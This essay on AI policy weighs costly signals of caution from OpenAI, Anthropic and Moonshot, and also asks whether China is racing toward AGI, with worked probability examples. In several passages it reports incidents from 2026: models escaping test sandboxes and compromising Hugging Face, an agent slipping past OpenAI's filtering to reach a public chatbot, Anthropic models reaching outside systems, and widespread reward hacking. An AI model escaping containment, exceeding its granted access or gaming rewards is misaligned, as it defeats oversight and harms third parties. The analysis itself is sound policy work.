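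An AI company can also do great harm without planning to. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, on the general point that "error is as important as malevolence". In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to target Hugging Face.

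Nuclear states have accidents too, as Able Archer nearly showed, but the difference in degree matters:

P(harm) = P(hostile) × P(harm if hostile) + P(not hostile) × P(harm by accident)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hostile nuclear state and a hostile AI company each have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, a well-meaning state has a 0.5 percent chance, and a well-meaning company has a 10 percent chance. If new evidence raises our confidence in an actor's good intentions from 90 to 99 percent, the risk from the state falls from about 5.5 percent to about 1 percent, while the risk from the company falls only from 14 percent to about 10 percent.

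Nearly all AI companies wish nobody harm, so it helps little to learn this about one of them. It is more useful to ask whether a company is *careful*, meaning that it plans to delay a release or stop a training run when it cannot show that it can control the model. To judge whether it has that intention, outsiders can look for acts that a less careful company would have considered too great a sacrifice.

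### Costly signals from companies

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four signalling mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. A public commitment to test models could tie a developer's hands, and building large testing facilities would be a sunk cost. Accounting for AI chip use in data centres would be a yearly cost. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret might be a reducible cost, because the developer could recover some of it later.

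The report's examples covered military AI, governments' talk of "democratic AI" and the release of language models. It concluded, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* repeats, that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. A government may lose an ally if it breaks a promise, but a company's customers may never have known about the promise.

Two of the examples were about companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a *system card*, a document describing the dangers its testers had found. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it informative but not very successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. Anthropic, by contrast, had given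 up revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report evidently caused trouble for her there. The New York Times later reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained to her that the criticism was harmful to the company.

System cards have since become a useful source of information but a weak signal of a company's intentions. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that the model was not "frontier" and did not need one. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI and Google had delayed other cards. Published cards can make bad results hard to notice. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the Mythos 5 model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking malicious instructions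 hidden in text and at handling risks of self-harm. Anthropic reported this, but under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

A company that publishes its own bad results tells outsiders something they would otherwise not know. Whether its model card includes results it would rather have left out is better evidence of how careful it is than whether it publishes a card at all.

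Delayed release has held up better. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave access only to chosen partners so that they could repair their defences first. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's point that developers recover the expense of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them money.

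A careless company might also have hesitated, because it could have been sued if criminals had used the model, and selling to a few large partners can be profitable. But most careless companies would have found a way to sell it more widely. Holding back a model now reveals less about a company's intentions. Later that month, a TIME article that CSET lists as *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) described several leading companies restricting their strongest models. In June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. If a company holds back a model because the government asked, that mainly shows its willingness to follow government requests.

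### OpenAI: two pauses and a proposal

OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. After the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the company paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and began to monitor risky work much more closely. It says the changes caused "great cost and delays" to research.

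The only figure OpenAI gave for the cost is that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. It does not plan to bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An expense that lasts as long as the company runs models is better evidence than a two-week stop, provided the company keeps the monitoring on, which outsiders cannot currently check.

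The pause delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level, and announced stronger safeguards. OpenAI launched Astra within days.

A less careful company might well have paused for two weeks too. The models had just broken into another business, and customers, regulators and staff would all have wanted to know what the company was doing about it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but also argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already left. Toner, by then a former board member, thought the pause was a good sign and a possible model for others.

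The second pause is somewhat stronger evidence. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety argument had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

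Nobody outside OpenAI had been badly hurt this time, so it was under less pressure to stop everything, and a careless company would probably have fixed the filter and carried on. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI needed the computing power for its customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that earlier that month the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. If idle training chips could serve customers instead, the pause was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what the chips did during those eleven days.

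On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* that developers keep building smarter AI but agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

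The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (strictly, word fragments) that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four words. A lower perplexity is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a careless developer could accept a limit on perplexity and keep making its models more powerful in other ways.

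Like China's 1963 call for all countries to destroy their nuclear weapons, the proposal carries little risk for its makers if they expect others to refuse. OpenAI has more to lose than China did, however, because it already has the models that a limit would affect. It also supports mandatory national safety rules, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The proposal will be much better evidence of OpenAI's intentions if the company names a numerical limit that its next model might exceed.

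OpenAI's dispute with its researchers points the other way, though how far is unclear. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

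Careful companies also dismiss people who mishandle secrets, so outsiders who do not know what the three told METR should not change their view of OpenAI much. The dismissals may matter more for their effect on later evidence. The three said in a letter that they feared colleagues had become less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, outsiders will hear about fewer problems, and a year without complaints from OpenAI's staff will be less reassuring than before.

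### Anthropic: a withdrawn promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if other companies did not. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

A company loses nothing by leaving a promise in place if it never expects to have to act on it. By withdrawing this one, Anthropic suggested that it might soon have had to give something up to keep it. Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge in 1993 for a similar reason. But the withdrawal alone does not show whether the company is careful. A careful company might sincerely believe that less careful ones would lead the field if it stopped, and saying so in advance would be more honest than breaking the promise later.

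The episode does show how little the original pledge constrained Anthropic. Nine months later, investors bought about $81 billion of the company's shares in the largest public offering on record. Anyone who treated the 2023 pledge as a costly signal had overestimated the penalty for abandoning it.

Anthropic's spending commitments make a future pause harder, because a developer with such large bills needs new models to sell. Fortune reported that the company's filings disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, mentions one reported example, $35 billion for six years of computing from the company Lambda. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the total commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. But the payments are spread over many years and the company is growing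 fast, so it may well be able to make them.

A careful developer that wanted to stay at the frontier would need the chips too, so contracts like these do not show that Anthropic is careless, but they do change what outsiders could infer from its later conduct. A three-month pause in 2027, with these bills arriving, would be far more convincing evidence of caution than the same pause in 2023. If Anthropic did not pause, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had judged its models safe or could not afford to stop.

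Anthropic's conduct since February has been mixed. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that it did not need to pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though Axios reports that they had not technically escaped, because they had internet access by mistake. According to The Signal, Anthropic then disclosed that more than 10 percent of its reinforcement learning environments had shown signs of being badly set up or of *reward hacking*, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. It also arranged an independent review with METR.

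That disclosure is some of the better evidence that Anthropic is careful. The figure was embarrassing, few outsiders could have discovered it, and a company that only wanted to defend its decision not to pause would have had good reason to leave it out.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn commitments. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have signed for the same reasons.

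Anthropic had already answered the main charge in August, when it told Axios that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make a pause necessary. In late November it added that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model for internal use does not make it safe. Its critics and defenders can agree on nearly all these facts, but they disagree about what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped, which nobody can learn from its conduct.

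### Moonshot: what did ten points cost?

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has a much shorter public record. According to The Next Web, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model was released on 23 October 2026. Removing the material cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

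Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of its 57.5-point gain and kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The sacrifice was real but small, since the same knowledge helps customers find flaws in their own software. A less careful company might have done the same to reassure foreign customers or officials in Beijing. A reduction to near the old score would have been much harder to explain as an effort to reassure them.

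In early November the company published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with the right computers can run and retrain it. Moonshot cannot withdraw it if someone finds a dangerous use. Removing dangerous material before training makes a model harder to corrupt than teaching it to refuse does. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological weapons material from the training data of small models, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. But those models could still use such information when someone gave it to them. A model that scores 81 percent has also plainly learned a lot about hacking anyway.

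Because the weights are open, outside testers can measure the released model's hacking score, which they cannot do as freely with a model on OpenAI's servers. But they cannot check the unfiltered version's score of 90.5 without access to that version, and they need that score to work out how much hacking ability Moonshot gave up. For now, the filtering is modest evidence of care in one area, from a company about which outsiders know little else.

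### Scoring companies against their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check systematically whether companies kept their promises, since it is easy to pick anecdotes that suit a conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

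| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence. Companies have good reasons not to publish security details, and on most points they had never promised to publish anything. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to produce documents. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can see that a company kept its word, not whether it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit the kind of company that signs them and require public proof.

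A company with a high score can still have serious failures. OpenAI ranked first, but its models broke into Hugging Face about a year and a half after the period the study covered. The 2023 commitments covered testing and reporting, but not whether a model could escape the test environment during the tests.

The quality of testing varies at least as much as the quantity. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about their leading models' dangerous abilities. For biology and chemistry, it lists more than ten evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, including a trial of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons. It rates Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and it found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. If DeepSeek ran tests without publishing them, it passed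 up an easy way to reassure people, perhaps because its main customers and regulators were not asking for the results.

Simula's reading of Anthropic's 2026 system card gives no score, but it takes into account how prominently the company reports a decline in safety. The yes-or-no method of Wang and colleagues would miss this, because a company earns the same point whether it reports the decline on the first page or deep inside a long document.

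### Constraints that do not depend on good intentions

AI companies often say they move fast because their competitors do. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought competition was too intense for any company to slow down on its own.

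The *prisoner's dilemma* is a standard model of such a situation. These invented figures show what one company gains, depending on what it and its rival do:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 0 |
| Company races | 10 | 4 |

Both companies would prefer slowing together (a payoff of 8 each) to racing together (4 each). But each gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. An observer who saw them race would learn nothing about whether either wanted to slow down.

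If a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 for racing, racing against a cautious rival yields 7, which is worse than the 8 from slowing down, but racing against a racing rival yields 1, which is still better than the 0 from slowing down. Each company should then slow down if it believes the other will, so credible signals become important. With a penalty of 5, slowing down is better in both cases, so the companies no longer need to trust each other.

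Even well-meaning companies can find it hard to signal their intentions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that outsiders can verify good practice only if companies use signals that the rest of the industry has adopted and uses as intended. Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on policy, warns in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that without such signals developers will cut corners on safety for fear that others will take advantage of them.

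A company that did not want to slow down would also say "We cannot slow down alone." The excuse is weakest when a developer is well ahead of its competitors, or when the safeguard takes little money or time. Protecting model weights from theft, where the scores were so poor, helps a company keep its lead, so competition is no reason to neglect it.

European law is meant to provide the penalty. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. Because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover, it may equal only two or three days' current sales for a company whose revenue is multiplying. The fine alone will not deter a developer that expects a delay to cost more, or that doubts anyone will catch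 it. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would harm the developer much more.

The European act has already changed some company paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks under the act and a California law on frontier AI, and covers some risks from models it uses only internally. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research applies to such tests. If that argument prevails, the act will not cover the stage of development at which the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

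Outside audits could help with careless, unlucky and dishonest companies alike. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, making a new set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

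These promises are easier to judge than those of 2023 because they have deadlines. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Readers will learn much more from an audit if the auditor can test unreleased models, talk to staff in private and publish its findings without permission. The quarrel over METR suggests that at least one company and some of its former researchers disagree about how freely people should talk to outside evaluators.

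A shortage of chips slows a developer that wants to race, but a long contract for more chips makes it expensive to wait. Employees also constrain companies because they can leave, and Freedman's comment about OpenAI's pause implies that the company had to take this into account. But a company that has automated most of its programming needs fewer employees each year, so their threat to resign may become less effective just when it would be most useful.

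### Judging a new developer

Suppose a company called Northgate, unknown two years ago, announces a model as capable as the leading companies' models. An official wants to know whether the company is careful. She has no record to go on, so she starts with even odds and estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if Northgate were careful and if it were careless. All the figures are invented.

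| Evidence about Northgate | If careful | If careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says that safety comes first | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| It supports shared limits, without naming a number | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| It publishes test results that embarrass it | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| It postpones its main product by six weeks, while short of chips | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| It refuses outside auditors access to unreleased models | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

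Multiplying the ratios gives 2.4, so the odds that Northgate is careful rise from even to 2.4 to 1, or about 71 percent. The slogan about safety doesn't change the odds. The embarrassing results raise them most, but the refusal of access cancels most of that increase.

The shortage of chips also affects how much the official can infer from the delay. If she learned that Northgate had plenty of chips and postponed the product anyway, she might put the chance of a careless company doing so at 10 percent instead of 25. The ratio for the delay would then be 4, and the probability that Northgate is careful would rise to 86 percent. She could learn more by asking its cloud provider about its chip supply than by listening to another dozen speeches. She should also check whether the delay and the embarrassing results came from the same failed test. If they did, they are not independent, and she should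 not multiply both ratios.

Suppose that a careful Northgate has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident in the next year and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If she is 71 percent confident that Northgate is careful, she should put the overall risk at about 9.4 percent. Proof that Northgate was careful would lower her estimate to 5 percent. Requiring secure test environments that halve the risk of an accident at any company, careful or not, would lower the risk to about 4.7 percent, and the reduction would not depend on her being right about Northgate's intentions.

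## Governments and AI: reading Chinese and American talk of a race

American developers often say that if they slow down, China will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. China's government wants a strong AI industry, but people disagree about whether it plans to reach AGI before the United States and would give up a lot of money or political control to do so.

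The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a shared race powerful but misleading, because only American companies are racing. Early in 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic. It judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about government policy, but warned that this might change.

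### Who speaks for China, and to whom

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy in August 2025, a month after the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the Chinese policy mentions neither competition nor America. It aims to bring AI into six areas of the economy and government, with targets of 70 percent integration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its main readers are Chinese officials, whose promotions depend partly on visible results in fields Beijing favours. That makes it better evidence of China's intentions than a speech to foreigners, though a government would be unlikely to describe a secret programme in it.

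Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, told foreigners at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Ding has real authority over the subject. But Washington was tightening its controls on chip exports that month, and even if China were racing from behind, it would have wanted the Americans to relax.

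Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, by contrast, called AGI his company's ultimate goal in February 2025 and gave a commercial reason. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, he said, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. That September he told Alibaba's cloud computing conference that AGI was only the beginning and that the final aim was superintelligence, which would improve itself. Wu's company sells computing power, and its share price jumped on the day of the speech. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, have also said they are aiming for AGI.

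The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, endorsed developing it in spring 2023, some foreigners concluded that China had joined the race. But a couple of months later the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, and seemed to use it for systems that can do several kinds of task.

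Even Chinese experts who use the term in the stronger sense may not want what American developers want. *Superintelligence development*, a China Daily interview reprinted in Macau Post Daily, distinguishes AGI, a useful tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, from superintelligence, a life-like entity that people might not be able to control. An official who accepts this distinction could sincerely promote AGI while fearing superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

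Party writers have become more worried about AI. *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (2026), published in June in the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*, described AI as a tool without a mind of its own. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, blamed American neglect of safety and wanted AI kept under human control. By November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

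A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to fear one and to try to reach it first. The *Qiushi* article therefore weakens one argument that Beijing isn't racing, namely that its leaders have never taken the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that they have decided to race.

### Money and chips

Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (Chan, 2026). On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

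The gap in computing power is also large. Chan said American data centres were deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that Chinese companies, especially start-ups, could not get computing power on that scale. Suppose a leading Chinese data centre has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. If both were equally efficient, a three-month training run at the American site would take more than three and a half years at the Chinese one. A developer that could train the same model with a quarter of the computation would finish there in about eleven months, which is why Chinese companies work so hard on efficiency. They can also use several sites at once, or rent chips in other countries.

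Washington is trying to cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Since 19 November, data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence for advanced chips. Chan lists computing power abroad among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close behind the American leaders.

Export controls make it hard to tell restraint from inability, as poverty and the Cultural Revolution did with China's nuclear arsenal. Red Flag Manuscripts admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. The same article urges the country to leave the Western path of piling up computing power and electricity, and suggests that the blockade may help it do so. By that account, China's different approach is at least partly a way of adapting to a shortage of chips.

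The chip shortage does not explain everything. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Companies and local governments had spread them across many smaller sites and left a lot of them underused. When the industry ministry funded projects labelled AGI, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips. A government that wanted AGI above all else could have gathered more chips in one place.

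China is also trying hard to end the chip shortage. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home, and the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures". Chinese manufacturers hoped to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. China has plenty of electricity for new data centres. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. But any country that relied on a rival for its chips would want its own, whether for AGI, car factories or missiles, so the programme is better evidence of what China will be able to do than of what it plans.

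### How Beijing treats its own developers

In March 2023 the search company Baidu demonstrated a chatbot, Ernie, but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it before the public could use it. Other companies have also needed several months to get a licence. Beijing evidently accepts some delay in exchange for control over what people read. But these rules apply to products for the public, and a developer could train a far more powerful model while waiting for permission to release a chatbot. Slow licensing is therefore good evidence against a rush to sell AI products, but weaker evidence against a rush to develop more powerful models.

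Chinese public money is spread widely. The Bank of China promised one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models and chips. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan requires provinces to contribute, and cities compete to give young companies vouchers for computing time, usually capped at $140,000 to $200,000. This pattern suits a government that wants AI in thousands of firms better than one that wants to fund a single enormous training run.

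The best evidence against a sprint is that Beijing has turned down powerful American chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested Nvidia had sold none by spring 2026. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Beijing limited purchases to protect China's own chip industry.

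Suppose that a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have a 20 percent chance of limiting such imports, and one more interested in its own chip industry a 60 percent chance. Someone who gave even odds that the government was in a hurry would then lower them to 1 to 3 on seeing the limits. But a government planning a long race might also accept worse chips for a few years to escape American control later, so the limits are almost no evidence against a long race.

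Chinese developers also give away many of their best models by publishing the weights, which lets rivals study them. This is only weak evidence that China isn't secretly seeking a decisive lead, because a developer that is behind gives the leaders little they don't already have, and it gains users. Graylin argues that the practice grew out of commercial competition, with Alibaba seeking customers for its cloud services and DeepSeek trying to attract researchers. He adds that the state can still redirect these companies when it sees an important national interest, and has recently pressed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

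### Is China racing?

The case that China is not racing is strong. Its leaders give provinces targets for using AI but no date for reaching AGI. They spread money thinly, make developers wait for licences, and have limited imports of better chips. They also have urgent problems that useful AI might ease. VandeHei points out that China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, which helps explain its interest in robots. He thinks the government worries most about AI turning against the Communist Party. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI.

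The same facts can support the view that China's calm words hide a race, since a country that is behind, and whose rival controls the best chips, gains nothing by announcing that it means to win. Keeping quiet would fit Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide one's capabilities and bide one's time. In 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that AI was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Chinese developers are trying to catch up on AI that improves itself, and jacquesthibs says that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If such work succeeds, Beijing could take it over without having started an AGI programme of its own.

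The more plausible version of this argument is that a shortage of chips is delaying a race. On this view, China's leaders spread AI through factories because they cannot yet build anything like the largest American data centres, and will change course once they can. Nothing they have done so far rules this out. According to American Affairs, Beijing has not settled on one approach and is letting several develop. If so, the plan that American analysts are trying to discover may not exist yet, much as Mao had not made up his mind about Korea when Zhou Enlai warned Washington.

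Some future events would help separate a real preference for wide use from a delayed race.

| Event | If Beijing prefers wide use | If Beijing is waiting to race |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories make plenty of advanced chips | Ministries spread them among provinces and industries | Ministries send most of them to one or two developers |
| Washington allows more chip sales | Beijing keeps limiting imports | Developers buy all they can, with official help |
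| A promising model breaks censorship rules | Regulators hold it up | Regulators exempt its developer |
| A Chinese developer takes the lead | It goes on publishing its best weights if that pays | It stops, on government orders |

The last of these is easy to misread, because companies also keep weights private to make money. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, less than two weeks after Moonshot had published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can infer little about the state from one company's decision, but if all the leading developers stopped releasing weights within a few weeks, that would be hard to explain as a change in the market.

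A secret programme would leave other traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal. If the best of them stopped publishing and large numbers of chips disappeared from the market, foreigners would have good reason to suspect a secret project.

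As of December 2026, the Chinese government does not appear to be racing to build AGI, though several Chinese companies are trying to build it. There is much less evidence about what Beijing would do if it had plenty of chips. That question matters a great deal for American policy, because export controls can slow a government that is determined to race but may also persuade a hesitant one that it needs to.

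### The view from Beijing

A Chinese analyst judging American intentions would find many threatening statements. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has warned of an "AI arms race", and others have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. OpenAI told the White House that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that export controls could help give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. In September 2026 President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the change.

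Many of these speakers were addressing other Americans and wanted something from them. Burgum was arguing for more electricity. OpenAI made its claim in a letter that also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. A good analyst in Beijing would therefore discount such remarks, and one in Washington would do the same with Wu's speech to his cloud customers.

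But the analyst might well not separate the companies from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon has since given some support to that view by awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

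The $650 billion in spending, however alarming it would look, is weak evidence of what the American government wants, because companies would also spend it if they merely expected to make a lot of money from AI. The export controls are better evidence, because the government imposed them even though American chip companies lose sales. They show that Washington wants to keep China behind, but not what it would do with its lead. Washington would also have imposed at least the narrower controls if its only fear were Chinese military AI.

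Some Chinese commentators leave little room for contrary evidence. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, cites experts quoted in China's Global Times. They say that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. If Beijing interpreted every American position as containment, it could learn nothing about American intentions from the debate and would dismiss even a sincere offer to slow down.

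Both governments have lately sounded more cooperative. In July Xi promoted open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, though AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that he also challenged American influence over the rules for AI in the speech. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. The two governments have not yet said what the guardrails are, so there are no specific terms for either to break.

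### Where the comparison with 1964 fails

Robert Johnson could predict that China would not use nuclear weapons first because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the United States would almost certainly have retaliated. A government that trains a powerful model faces no comparable threat of retaliation, because training is not an attack and most of what a model does is harmless.

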